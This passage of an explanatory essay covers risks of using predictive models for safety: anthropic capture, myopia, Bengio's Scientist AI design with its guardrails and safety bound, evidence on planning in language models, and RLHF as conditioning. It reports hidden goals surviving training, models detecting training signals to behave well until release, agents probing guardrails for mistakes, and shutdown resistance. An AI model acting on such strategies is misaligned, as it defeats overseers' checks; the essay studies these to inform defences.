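The last of the three dangers is anthropic capture. Anthropic reasoning means inferring which situation one is in from what one observes. A predictor that reasons this way may conclude that its training data could come from a simulation rather than the physical world. It might then predict an ordinary sequence of events followed by whatever the simulation's operators choose to do next. A future AI could exploit this to push the predictor's forecasts in almost any direction by running many simulations of it, or by being expected to run them.

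A model might assign a high probability to being in a simulation from the start, in which case the prompt makes no difference. Otherwise, an unlikely prompt can raise that probability, just as the lucky draw led the people in the predicted world to suspect they were simulated.

Conditioning can't remove the probability that the model assigns to a simulation. In the earlier banking example, a good report from the regulator made insolvency less probable because insolvent banks seldom get one. Evidence helps decide between two explanations only if it is more likely under one than the other, and a simulation can contain any document that the real world can. Users can avoid raising the probability of a simulation by keeping their requests ordinary, but then they lose most of the benefit of conditioning. This probability sets a second floor. Placing the prediction in the past lowers the first floor,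 but Hubinger and colleagues knew no similar way to lower the second.

They therefore looked for a safeguard in the model rather than the prompt. The contents of a simulated copy of its websites are irrelevant to a predictor with fixed, physical cameras. A general inductor lacks this protection because simulations are among the processes it considers. One hope the paper offers is that training may never give the model a reason to represent the simulation hypothesis, since it can predict text well without it. But a model that learns a very general method of searching for explanations will also find this one. The other hope is that a model might consider the hypothesis and refuse to act on it, as a person might refuse on principle to give in to blackmail. But a system with such a principle is closer to an agent than to a predictor.

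Two such models can behave identically on all ordinary text, so Hubinger and colleagues concluded that developers would probably need interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to be confident they had the right one.

### Where myopia helps

Myopia reduces only one of the three dangers, self-fulfilling prophecy, and only part of that. A myopic model won't distort today's forecast to make tomorrow's easier or to attract simpler questions, but it can still choose today's forecast for its effect on today's outcome. Myopia does nothing about hostile authors, because the hostile aims belong to the predicted AI and not to the predictor. When james.lucassen and evhub worked out their limit on unlikely requests, they had already assumed a perfectly myopic model. Myopia also doesn't prevent anthropic capture, since a model can optimize only its next word and still be wrong about where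 its data come from.

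## The case for training a predictor with no stake in outcomes

The 2023 programme looked for safe ways to use companies' existing language models, which meant relying on imitations of people. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build a different predictor from scratch. LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded, calls it Scientist AI. It is meant to estimate what is true and have no preference about what happens next.

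*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version of the system without equations. It combines a world model, which proposes theories to explain data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions. People would use the system to speed up research and to check actions that AI agents propose. To keep its forecasts from fulfilling themselves, it could make them for an imagined world in which it doesn't exist or affects nothing. This is close to the question put to a counterfactual oracle and has the same drawback, because the forecast describes a world its readers don't live in.

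In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe a predictor that forecasts the effects of its own answers but is never rewarded in training for causing them.

### Keeping claims apart from facts

People write for a purpose, such as to persuade or to sell. Bengio and colleagues suspect that a model trained to imitate human text also picks up human drives, including self-preservation. Companies then train the model on people's ratings, which rewards answers for their effect on the rater. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* attributes flattery, and unintended goals more generally, to this second step.

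A model trained by imitation also reproduces whatever claims are frequent in its data. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, imagine an internet flooded with the sentence "the Earth is flat". A model trained to imitate that text will repeat the claim. They propose contextualisation, which rewrites each piece of training data as something that certainly happened, in this case that a particular source said on a particular date that the Earth is flat. The predictor then learns from further copies about the people who make the claim, and it need not change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

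In the rewritten data, direct measurements, program outputs and proofs appear as plain facts. Nearly everything else appears as an act of communication, such as "the auditor stated in March that the bank was solvent". The predictor then has to estimate whether the bank was solvent.

The training procedure makes the predictor estimate that unknown. A second component, the Explainer, proposes statements that might account for a record, and the predictor assigns each a probability. Whenever someone in the data makes a claim, the Explainer must include the claim's being true as one possible explanation. For example, the single fact that the bank was solvent would explain the auditor's statement, the regulator's report and the payments that arrived on time.

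In the earlier audit example, a language model given a clean audit would still write about an insolvent bank in one story out of eighteen. A user of Scientist AI could ask whether the bank is insolvent and should get a probability of 0.055. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio, described the change as replacing "What would a human say next?" with "What is probably true?"

All this depends on the predictor interpreting the plain-fact wording as users do. It might instead learn to read "the bank is solvent" as "informed people would say that the bank is solvent". The two readings differ only when the evidence misleads everyone, as with the picture in front of the camera in the diamond vault. Bengio and colleagues expect the predictor to learn the literal reading because it is simpler and fits better with measurements, paraphrases and contradictions from many sources. They treat this as an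 assumption to test, for example by asking about the same claim in both forms. They also concede that a network could contain beliefs that it can't express in words, so their approach only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

### One target, fixed in advance

Let P₀ be a prior over causal models of the world, one that favours short descriptions, and let Dₙ be the rewritten dataset, which stays fixed throughout training. The predictor's target is the Bayesian posterior, so the right answer to a question about y in context x is

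Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

The developers' choice of prior and data determines the best answer to every question. The training objective J is zero if the predictor Q gives all of these answers and positive otherwise, so there is exactly one best predictor, and its answers don't depend on what anybody does with them. This is why Bengio and colleagues expected in 2025 that more computing power would make the system safer, whereas it tends to make agents more dangerous.

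The 2026 paper calls such answers honest, but they can still be wrong. Suppose the data can't show whether depositors react to forecasts with a strength of 0.5 or 0.25. If both are equally likely, the predictor averages them to get 0.1 + 0.375p, whose fixed point is 0.16. That forecast will be off by 0.02 whichever strength is correct. A curious scientist might publish an alarming forecast to see how depositors react, but Fornasiere and colleagues say their system would have no drive to run such experiments and would keep averaging.

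### Forecasting an effect without gaining from it

A published forecast is both a cause of what follows and a sign of what the forecaster knew. Suppose that when the published probability of failure is p, sound banks fail with probability 0.1 + 0.5p and weak ones with probability 0.3 + 0.5p. An earlier system published the fixed points, 0.2 for sound banks and 0.6 for weak ones, which match the failure rates they produce. In the records, banks with a forecast of 0.6 fail 60% of the time, but all of them are weak. A sound bank given the same forecast would fail only 40% of the time.

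Causal theory has a notation for separating the two. The expression do(output = q) means setting the output to q from outside, whatever the predictor would have answered. Such an intervention can change estimates of the future but not of the past, so it reveals nothing about the bank's books. Bengio and colleagues require the predictor to answer questions of the form

Q(bank fails | x, do(output = q)).

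For the original bank, the correct answer is 0.1 + 0.5q. The predictor can model exactly how depositors will react to every possible forecast q, but it can't improve its score by influencing them, because it doesn't choose q and training doesn't score it on what happens after people read q. When training includes simulated events that follow from a forecast, no gradient passes back through the forecast, as with the stop-gradient in ordinary training.

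The same restriction covers the whole training process. The objective, the updates and the choice of which version to keep must not reward a predictor for the real, predicted or desired consequences of releasing its answers. Fornasiere and colleagues call the resulting signal "myopic" because it rewards only accuracy on the question at hand.

A consequence-blind predictor also has no reason to steer, because it ignores its own influence, but this can make its published forecasts wrong. Consequence-invariant training lets the predictor account for its influence without rewarding it for using that influence.

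Learning to answer the do-questions is harder than stating them, because each real forecast shows what followed from only one value of q. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases in which forecasts change outcomes. They also require future events to follow mechanisms already at work in the past, so the predictor could learn how depositors would react to its forecasts from how they reacted to human forecasters. Fornasiere and colleagues call evaluating such questions accurately an open problem.

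### A test for favouritism among futures

Consequence-invariance also has a mathematical definition. Take any shuffle σ of the possible futures that leaves the past alone and preserves prior probabilities, such as swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. A predictor is consequence-invariant if its answers follow every such shuffle:

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

σQ is the predictor that answers each question as Q answers the shuffled question. An objective J is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ). A training process is consequence-invariant if it is as likely to move from σQ to σQ′ as from Q to Q′. Training then can't favour one future over another that was equally likely beforehand.

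Bengio and colleagues illustrate the definition with a number that moves up or down by one at each step. If the published forecast gives a move up a probability between 1/4 and 3/4, that becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is correct. A predictor could drive the number towards 10 by forecasting 3/4 when the number is below 10 and 1/4 when it is above. Checking accuracy wouldn't expose the steering, because each forecast would be accurate.

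Checking for invariance would reveal the predictor that steers towards 10. Swapping up and down turns position 5 into position −5, so an invariant predictor that forecasts 3/4 at 5 must forecast 1/4 at −5. The steering predictor forecasts 3/4 at both.

However, the protection is incomplete. A predictor that pulls the number towards 0 from both sides passes the test, because 0 is its own mirror image. The definition also doesn't cover outcomes that the past already determines. And real outcomes, such as a bank's failure and its survival, are rarely this symmetric.

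Bengio and colleagues proved that the posterior is consequence-invariant. They require the objective and the training process to be consequence-invariant too, but not every partly trained predictor, because such predictors will make lopsided errors. They admit that the property is hard to check from a predictor's behaviour, and they have only an informal argument that it rules out rewards for consequences.

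### Moving the choice to the scaffold

Since the predictor has an answer for every q, something else must decide which q people see. That is the job of the scaffold, the program code around the predictor. It looks for a forecast that satisfies the consistency condition

q = Q(y | x, do(output = q)).

This is the same fixed-point condition, but with the predictor's estimate of the reaction function instead of the true one. For the original bank, the scaffold returns 0.2.

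Sometimes no forecast satisfies the condition, as with the bank that a government rescues only if the forecast probability of failure is 0.5 or more. The scaffold may then choose the forecast that comes closest. Here that is 0.5, which triggers the rescue, so the bank can't fail and the forecast is badly wrong.

When several forecasts satisfy the condition, the scaffold must choose among them by explicit criteria that people can audit. Bengio and colleagues allow it to prefer the forecast with the lowest predicted probability of harm. In the first S-shaped bank example, where the fixed points are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the scaffold would choose 0.1 if bank failure counts as harm.

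Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences, which is to pick the prediction that "commits the least about the future". If that means the most uncertain forecast, the scaffold would publish 0.5, and five times as many banks would fail. Heitzig offers set-valued answers as another such rule. Ignoring consequences makes sense for a neural network, whose reasoning nobody can read, but is harder to justify for a short written rule because anyone can check what it favors.

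Before releasing a forecast, the scaffold also consults a guardrail. People name a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates its probability if the forecast goes out and if the system stays silent. With logit p = ln(p/(1 − p)) and c for the context, the guardrail withholds the forecast when

logit Q(H | c, do(output = q)) − logit Q(H | c, do(no output)) ≥ α,

where α is a threshold that people choose. If H is the failure of the bank, and the S-shaped bank fails with probability 0.1 when nobody publishes anything, the figures are as follows.

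| Bank | Risk if the system is silent | Forecast | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original bank | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.81 |
| S-shaped, low fixed point | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| S-shaped, high fixed point | 0.1 | 0.9 | 4.39 |
| Bank with f(p) = 0.009 + 0.99p | 0.009 | 0.9 | 6.90 |

With α = 1, the guardrail releases the forecast of 0.2 for the original bank, even though this doubles the bank's risk. It withholds the ruinous forecast of 0.9 that ordinary training would reach for the last bank, so it is an improvement here.

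Withholding a forecast works only if doing so is harmless. Depositors who learn that the system withholds its forecast when it predicts a panic may start one as soon as a forecast is withheld. Bengio and colleagues assume that withholding is the cautious option and say that other situations need a separate analysis.

### The safety bound

Real training will stop short of the posterior, and the resulting predictor might be dangerous. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if releasing its answers, even behind the guardrail, would raise the log-odds of H by more than a limit, A_safe, over the whole period of use. They consider harms that would require many coordinated errors, such as a system's escape from human oversight. A dangerous predictor would have to underestimate the risk repeatedly, on exactly the questions where underestimating it allows the harm.

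They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss, and prove that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when the network's weights are random. C_bad is an upper limit on how many times training can multiply that share within a band. If at most one predictor in a million is dangerous in any band before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most 100 times as common there, the probability of ending up with one is at most one in 10,000.

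Before training, the dangerous share in each band is at most R_shell. Training multiplies that share by at most C_bad, so afterward it is at most C_bad × R_shell. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it can't exceed C_bad × R_shell either. Proving this bound is easier than showing that C_bad and R_shell are small.

| Part of the safety case | Status |
|---|---|
| The bound holds for a given C_bad | Proved |
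| R_shell is small | Argued, because a dangerous predictor must coordinate many errors |
| C_bad is small | Assumed, with the argument that training gets no signal about which predictors are dangerous |
| The posterior itself is safe behind the guardrail | Assumed |

A mental-health chatbot illustrates the argument about R_shell. A guardrail checks each reply, and H is severe harm to 100 users who were healthy at the start. Suppose harming each user takes 100 replies that the guardrail wrongly passes, so H requires 10,000 errors. If 1% of the predictors in a band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

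The theorem doesn't assume independence, and Bengio and colleagues present the figure only as an illustration. But a hidden goal would make the errors dependent, since a predictor that wanted to harm users would make all 10,000 errors for one reason. The risk then depends on how often a network that predicts well contains such a goal. By the earlier simplicity argument, a goal that takes 20 extra bits to describe would be about a million times rarer than honest prediction. That is rare, but far more likely than 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. Bengio and colleagues concede in the paper's appendix that dangerous predictors may be much more common if the harmful errors barely affect the training loss.

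C_bad is no easier to determine. A large enough value would satisfy the requirement for almost any training process, but the bound is useless once the product reaches 1. Nobody can compute either factor directly. Researchers could search for dangerous predictors within narrow bands of loss. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't confirm it.

Readers who doubt the assumption about C_bad can rely on a simpler result instead. As training approaches the posterior, the predictor's risk approaches the posterior's. This result doesn't cover predictors from earlier in training, and it still assumes that the posterior is safe behind the guardrail.

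Checking each answer separately doesn't establish that assumption. Suppose 100 forecasts each add 0.05 to the log-odds of a bank's failure, which is far below an α of 1. If the effects add up, they raise the probability of failure from 0.1 to about 0.94. Bengio and colleagues suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the method to later work. They also judge danger by the posterior's probabilities, so a harm that the data gave no reason to expect doesn't count.

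### Retraining and hidden goals

The outcomes of released forecasts are not in the data that trained the predictor, but developers may add them to the next predictor's training data. That predictor would then learn from outcomes that earlier forecasts influenced. Suppose a system has published 0.2 for many banks like the original one, and 20% of them have failed. If a new predictor attributed that entire failure rate to the banks' own weakness, it would expect a failure probability of 0.2 + 0.5q for a published forecast q. The scaffold would then publish 0.4, and 30% of banks would fail. Contextualised data should prevent this mistake, as long as it includes the system's own forecasts.

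It will be harder to keep consequences out of people's decisions about which systems to keep. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers from selecting predictors by their results after release, but a company will naturally drop a design whose live forecasts were poor. Over many generations of systems, this amounts to the search over training methods that Treutlein and Hudson warned about, even if every training run obeyed the rules.

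Banning rewards for consequences also does not rule out an inner optimiser, a network that has come to pursue its own goal during training. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a network would still need the same rare pattern of errors, whatever caused that pattern. They add that a hidden goal would have to survive the Explainer, which breaks an answer into written steps, each with a probability that must be consistent with the others.

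The predictor also keeps no memory between questions. In *Introducing LawZero*, Bengio describes the aim as an AI that is "memory-less and state-less". This makes long schemes harder, but Hudson and Treutlein pointed out that copies that reason alike can coordinate without memory.

Research from LawZero itself adds to the worry. In 2026 Fornasiere and others reported that language models can detect dropout and random noise in their own internal activity. Developers have used dropout in training, so a model might infer from it that training is under way, whatever the data. A network with a hidden goal could use such a signal to behave well until release. The finding concerns language models, and nobody has shown that a Scientist AI predictor would do the same.

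### Other predictors and agents

The bound covers a single predictor, and Bengio and colleagues leave open whether several would be safe together. Suppose two companies publish forecasts for the first S-shaped bank, and depositors react to the average. If one company publishes 0.9, the only consistent forecast for the other is also 0.9. The second company's scaffold can no longer choose 0.1, however carefully people wrote its rules. If it withholds its forecast, depositors see only the first company's 0.9.

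The scaffold may also contain an agent. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe one that proposes to install a software patch. The predictor estimates whether the patch will fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or open a new weakness, and the system compares these estimates with preset limits before letting the agent install the patch. The agency is then in a part of the system that people can inspect and restrict.

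But an agent trying to get its plans approved will look for the guardrail's mistakes. If the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in a thousand, an agent that tries 1,000 independent variants has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Bengio and colleagues exclude hostile queries and agents built on the predictor from their guarantee. They also acknowledge that a definition of harm that could withstand such pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. Lu and Bengio therefore treat the predictor as one layer of protection, alongside limited permissions, independent checks and monitoring that the agent can't detect.

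Outside criticism is also strongest here. *Some Thoughts on Bengio’s Scientist AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the system would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI, and that the method falls short in both theory and practice. The post also questions whether an AI that can't model itself could predict the world. The 2026 design avoids this problem because its predictor has variables for its own published answers. The design is more vulnerable to the criticism about agents, because its safety case covers only the predictor and many customers will want a system that acts.

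### What exists so far

Neither the 2026 paper nor LawZero's overview reports results from a trained Scientist AI predictor. In March 2026 Fornasiere and colleagues wrote that they were testing each component at increasing scale. Bengio and colleagues list what contextualisation must achieve but give no finished algorithm for it. Developers would have to apply contextualisation to a large part of the world's text. They would then have to train a network from random weights, because a pre-trained language model might already have absorbed the drives of the people who wrote its training text.

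They argue that the predictor need not be less capable than a language model, since the rewritten data keep all the original information and add its source. In principle, anyone could recover next-word predictions by asking the predictor how likely each continuation of a text is, but they haven't tested this in practice. As a cheaper first experiment, they propose fine-tuning an existing language model on contextualised data with the new objective to see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately.

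## Are today's language models still predictors?

The 2023 plan needs a model that only predicts, and that chooses each word only for that word's own score. Only pre-training, in which a model learns from existing text, could produce such a model, and it may not have done so. Developers then train the model further on people's ratings and, by late 2026, on long tasks it carries out as an agent. Even if pre-training did produce the right kind of model, this later training may have turned it into something else.

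### What pre-training rewards

A language model reads a document one token at a time and gives a probability to every possible next token. If it gave probability q to the token that really came next at position j, its loss there is ℓⱼ = −ln q. Training minimises the sum

ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ.

Although each term scores a single prediction, which makes the objective look myopic, the predictions share computation. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, stores intermediate results at every position and can use them at later ones. The loss at position j, ℓⱼ, therefore depends partly on computation at earlier positions, and training to lower ℓⱼ adjusts that computation too.

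*How LLMs are and are not myopic* (janus, 2023) concludes that pre-training rewards accuracy over the whole sequence. A model will give up a little accuracy on the next token for a larger gain on later ones, and when the next token is easy to predict, it can use most of its computation on what follows. For example, the next word after "The Eiffel Tower" is almost certainly "is", but models already start retrieving facts about the tower, such as its location.

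Pre-training still does not reward a model for choosing a token that would make the rest of the document easier to predict, because the next input is always the document's actual token, whatever the model predicted.

Take the earlier example of news stories about banks, 1% of which close on the first day. Suppose the rest of the story adds 1 to the loss if the bank closes and 3 if it stays open. If the model gives closure a probability p, its expected loss is

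−0.01 ln p − 0.99 ln(1 − p) + 2.98.

The last term is the average loss on the rest of the story. That text comes from the file, so the term doesn't depend on p, and the best p is 0.01. Suppose instead that the story continued from the model's own choice of word, and training gave that choice credit for the loss on everything after it. The last term would become 3 − 2p, and the best p would rise to about 0.51.

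Caspar Oesterheld separated the two effects with a toy model in a comment on janus's post. One component, f, processes an input x. Its output goes to g₁, which predicts z₁, and to g₂, which also receives the true z₁ and predicts z₂. Training adjusts f to improve both predictions, so if f has limited capacity, it will lose some accuracy on z₁ to help with z₂. Training adjusts g₁ only to improve the prediction of z₁. Suppose x is 10, z₁ is the tenth Fibonacci number (55) and z₂ is the eleventh (89). The component g₁ could try to help g₂ by outputting 55.0000000000034, which encodes the ninth number, 34, in its last digits. But g₂ receives the true z₁ instead of g₁'s output, so the extra digits only increase g₁'s error, and training removes them.

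Janus calls pre-training "consequence-blind" because the text exists before the model does. In the terms Bengio and colleagues later used, this is closer to consequence-invariance, since it describes what training rewards rather than what the model knows. Janus also warns that the assumption is weakening, because training sets now include text that earlier models wrote or influenced. It isn't clear what a model should predict when the text is its own.

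### Cutting the gradients from later words

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, measured how much models prepare for later text. They compared ordinary models with models given what they call myopic training, in which the loss at one position can't adjust the computation at earlier positions. A myopic model can still use its earlier computation, but that computation was never trained for later use. If the myopic model does as well as an ordinary one, the features that help with the present token also happen to help later, and Wu and colleagues call these features breadcrumbs. If it does worse, the ordinary model must have been computing some features specifically for later tokens, which they call pre-caching.

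The first experiment used an artificial task that requires pre-caching. At some positions the answer is a sum of sines, one for each of the last ten inputs. A small network has difficulty computing all ten at once, but it can compute one at each step and store it. Ordinary training reduced the normalised error to between 0.003 and 0.096, while myopic training left it between 0.97 and 1.26. Always answering zero gives an error of 1.26. The network with ordinary training stored the sines even when only one position in a hundred needed them, so about 90% of the stored values were never useful.

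Ordinary language needs much less preparation. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens each.

| Training | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

The difference of 0.12 means that the ordinary model typically gave the correct token about 13% more probability than the myopic one. Access to earlier positions lowers the loss by 2.05, and the myopic model achieved 94% of that reduction. In a further test, a new model could use the ordinary model's stored computations but only had to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, so preparing for later tokens raises the ordinary model's loss on the next token by only about 0.02.

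When Wu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Pythia models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap widened steadily from 70 million upwards. These models had already had ordinary pre-training, so part of the gap may come from having to undo its effects. Janus reports a similar trend from informal experiments with four pairs of models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but gives no figures and warns readers not to treat the experiments as strong evidence. All of these models are tiny by today's standards, so the results are better evidence that the gap grows with model size than of how large it is in current models.

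A small gap would be useful for safety. Wu and colleagues suggest that myopic models might be easier to interpret, because everything they compute at a position serves the next token. Their multiplication experiments suggest that models rely on pre-caching to do hidden computation while reading or writing meaningless filler tokens.

### Planned rhymes

The best-known evidence that language models look ahead comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before it began this second line, its internal activity already contained features for "rabbit" and "habit". A feature is a pattern of activity that researchers can match to a concept. When the team suppressed the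 "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". The team also injected the feature for "rabbit" or "green" as the model completed a random sample of 25 poems, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time.

Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. Their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from those successes.

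This is all compatible with the myopia that the 2023 plan needs. A poet who intends to end a line on "rabbit" chooses the earlier words to suit, so a good predictor of those words has to consider the rhyme. The model looks ahead to get the present word right. To show that it isn't myopic, researchers would have to find it choosing a less likely word because that makes the rest of the line easier to predict. The poetry experiments don't test for that. Claude 3.5 Haiku also had further training after pre-training, which may have contributed to its planning.

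Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, avoided that complication by testing 23 openly available models, most of them both before and after further training. They measured the average difference in internal activity between first lines with one rhyme and those with another, and added it at a single token near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme at the end of the second line and some of the words leading up to it. They also deleted the first line and the final word of the second, then asked the model to supply that word again. It produced the original rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line must have been leading toward that rhyme. Even models with a billion parameters and models with only pre-training showed some planning, although the effects were stronger in larger models and after further training.

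Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a stricter standard for planning and found less of it. They count a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word both causes it to write that word and shapes the text before it. In one test, a model has to complete "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an", because the next word will be "accountant". Of the Qwen-3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, only the largest did this reliably, and the smallest always wrote "a". In couplets, they could switch larger models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words leading up to the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words did, and even the 14-billion-parameter model seldom planned several tokens ahead.

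Information about a later word can also be present without being used. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested models with up to 70 billion parameters and could read the coming rhyme from the larger models' activity at the line break. Replacing that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme changed the rhyme in up to 63% of attempts in Gemma-3-27B. It had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, because those models kept referring back to the last word of the first line. In ordinary prose, the activity at one position did not help predict the token eight places later. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) also found that how far ahead such information extends depends on the task. It extended a few tokens in text generated from an artificial grammar and much further in path-finding problems.

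| Kind of looking ahead | Does pre-training reward it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Considering later words to predict the next one | Yes | Planned rhymes, "an" before "accountant" |
| Doing work now that only later words need | Yes | Higher loss under myopic training |
| Choosing a word to make later words easier to predict | No | None of these experiments tests for it |

Hanna and Ameisen suggest a reason planning develops so slowly. If a model fails to predict "an" in training, the training text supplies it anyway, and the model can then predict "accountant" without having planned for it. Training on recorded text thus gives a model less incentive to plan, as well as no incentive to steer. Hanna and Ameisen expect more pressure to plan when a model has to continue from its own mistakes, as in reinforcement learning.

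### When further training amounts to conditioning

If the RLHF conditioning hypothesis is right, training on people's ratings only selects a conditional of the pre-trained model, so the result is still a predictor. The mathematical case comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. In the usual method, developers adjust a model π to maximise

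J(π) = E[r(x)] − β · KL(π, π₀),

where r(x) is the reward for a text x, π₀ is the pre-trained model and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the texts that π writes, and measures how far the model has moved. The earlier formula for the ideal result was

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this for r(x) and substituting it into the objective gives

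J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π, π\*).

The first term is constant, and the divergence is zero only when π equals π\*, so no other model can do better than π\*. If the reward rules out some texts and is equal for all others, π\* is the pre-trained model conditioned on writing a permitted text.

Without the penalty, the model would end up producing only the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Korbak and colleagues conclude that the method works because of the penalty, and that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for describing it.

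An ideal conditional can look like a planner. Suppose a pre-trained model opens half of its bank stories with "rumours" and half with "results". The bank fails in 18% of the first group and 2% of the second, or 10% overall. Raters like drama and give stories of failure 2 extra points, and β is 1. After ideal training, the bank fails in 45% of the stories, and 66% of all the stories open with "rumours". The model now favours "rumours" because of the endings that tend to follow it. But a plain predictor asked to continue "an exciting story about a bank" would also favour "rumours", because exciting stories more often begin that way.

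Seeing a model steer its text is not enough to tell whether it is an agent or a conditioned predictor. An early experiment, *Steering Behaviour: Testing for (Non-)Myopia in Language Models*, reported that OpenAI's fine-tuned InstructGPT models steered away from toxic content, which could be a sign that they weren't myopic. A commenter replied that an ordinary predictor would do the same if its prompt described an assistant that never says anything offensive.

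The bank stories also show that developers lose a direct forecast about the world even if the hypothesis is true. The 45% figure is the share of failing banks in stories that raters would reward, so anyone who uses the model's text as evidence about the world has to allow for the raters' preferences.

Real training only approximates π\*. Korbak and colleagues point out that the reward usually comes from a second model trained on ratings, and that the model being trained can exploit this second model's mistakes. They also note that raters in two studies agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. Hubinger and colleagues add that an explicit penalty often makes little difference in practice.

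The equation also fits too many models. Any trained model π that gives some probability to every text π₀ could write is the ideal result for the reward β ln(π/π₀), even if it is a schemer. Calling a trained model a conditional of the original is therefore informative only if the condition is fairly simple and the model hasn't moved far from the original.

### Why long tasks strain the hypothesis

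An agent takes many steps, reads the result of each, and often gets its reward only at the end. The length of the task alone doesn't invalidate the proof. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates it for trajectories, the sequences of states from the start of a task to the end.

The trouble is that the environment supplies part of the trajectory, and training can't change that part. Suppose a model manages a bank's reserves and can choose an investment that always earns 6 or a gamble that earns 10 or nothing with equal probability. Before training it chooses each half the time, the reward equals the earnings, and β is 1. Reinforcement learning can change the choice but not the odds, so it weights each option by the exponential of its average reward, which is e⁶ for the investment and e⁵ for the gamble. The trained model takes the safe investment 73% of the time. Conditioning weights each possible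 history by the exponential of its own reward, so the histories in which the gamble pays off dominate, and the conditioned predictor gambles 96% of the time. Training on real outcomes teaches a model which actions work, but a predictor conditioned on success describes histories in which things went well, often through luck. The two methods are guaranteed to agree only if the environment involves no chance.

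Training can also amount to conditioning on something extremely unlikely. With β = 0.1, an advantage of 2 points multiplies a text's odds by e²⁰, or about 500 million. A text that the pre-trained model would have written once in 100 million tries then has a probability of about 83%. In the earlier discussion of hostile authors, a request became unsafe once its probability fell below the probability the model assigned to a hidden AI, such as one in a thousand. So intense reinforcement learning could be a dangerous way to condition a model even if conditioning is all it does.

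Reinforcement learning also differs from pre-training in that an agent's words and actions determine what it reads next, and training gives them credit for what follows, as in the version of the bank story where the best p was 0.51. Training then no longer encourages the model to care only about its current output. It can at most encourage a weaker kind of myopia, in which the model cares about the present episode and nothing after it.

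Hubinger and colleagues proposed several tests of the hypothesis. One is to look for a prompt that makes the pre-trained model behave like the fine-tuned one. Another is to see how easily a little retraining restores the original predictions. A third is to compare the model's signs of agency, such as resistance to being shut down or a wish for money, with those of people, since a model that only predicts people shouldn't show much more. They conceded that none of these behavioural checks would expose a model that was hiding its aims. The prompt test is also harder to interpret for agents, because if no prompt works, the model may have stopped being a predictor or may just have learned a new skill.

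### Does text about AI shape how assistants behave?

If a language model trained as an assistant is still partly a predictor, the assistant is a character, or persona, that the model writes. Its prompt and training lead it to write what an AI assistant would write, and it fills in the details from the text about AI systems in its training data. Much of that text, from science fiction to AI safety research, describes systems that deceive people or resist control. In 2025 Alex Turner called the possible result self-fulfilling misalignment, in which models behave badly partly because their training data led them to predict that AIs do.

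In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this by training four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Each was trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of further material. One model had ordinary data, and another had data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two had ordinary data plus about 1% synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and stories. These documents described AIs choosing harmful actions for one model and good actions for the other.

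The researchers then asked the models 4,174 questions about what an AI assistant would do in a difficult situation. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, and the rest tested whether any effect carried over to new situations.

| Training data | Harmful choices, situations in the documents | Harmful choices, new situations |
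|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

Stories of good conduct had a large effect, which carried over fully to new situations. The evidence that stories of bad conduct do harm is weaker. Adding more of them had an effect of 6 percentage points in situations that matched the stories and no effect in others. Filtering made a clear difference, but the filter flagged about 9% of the pre-training data, including fiction about other hostile non-human beings, so it may have removed more than opinions about AI.

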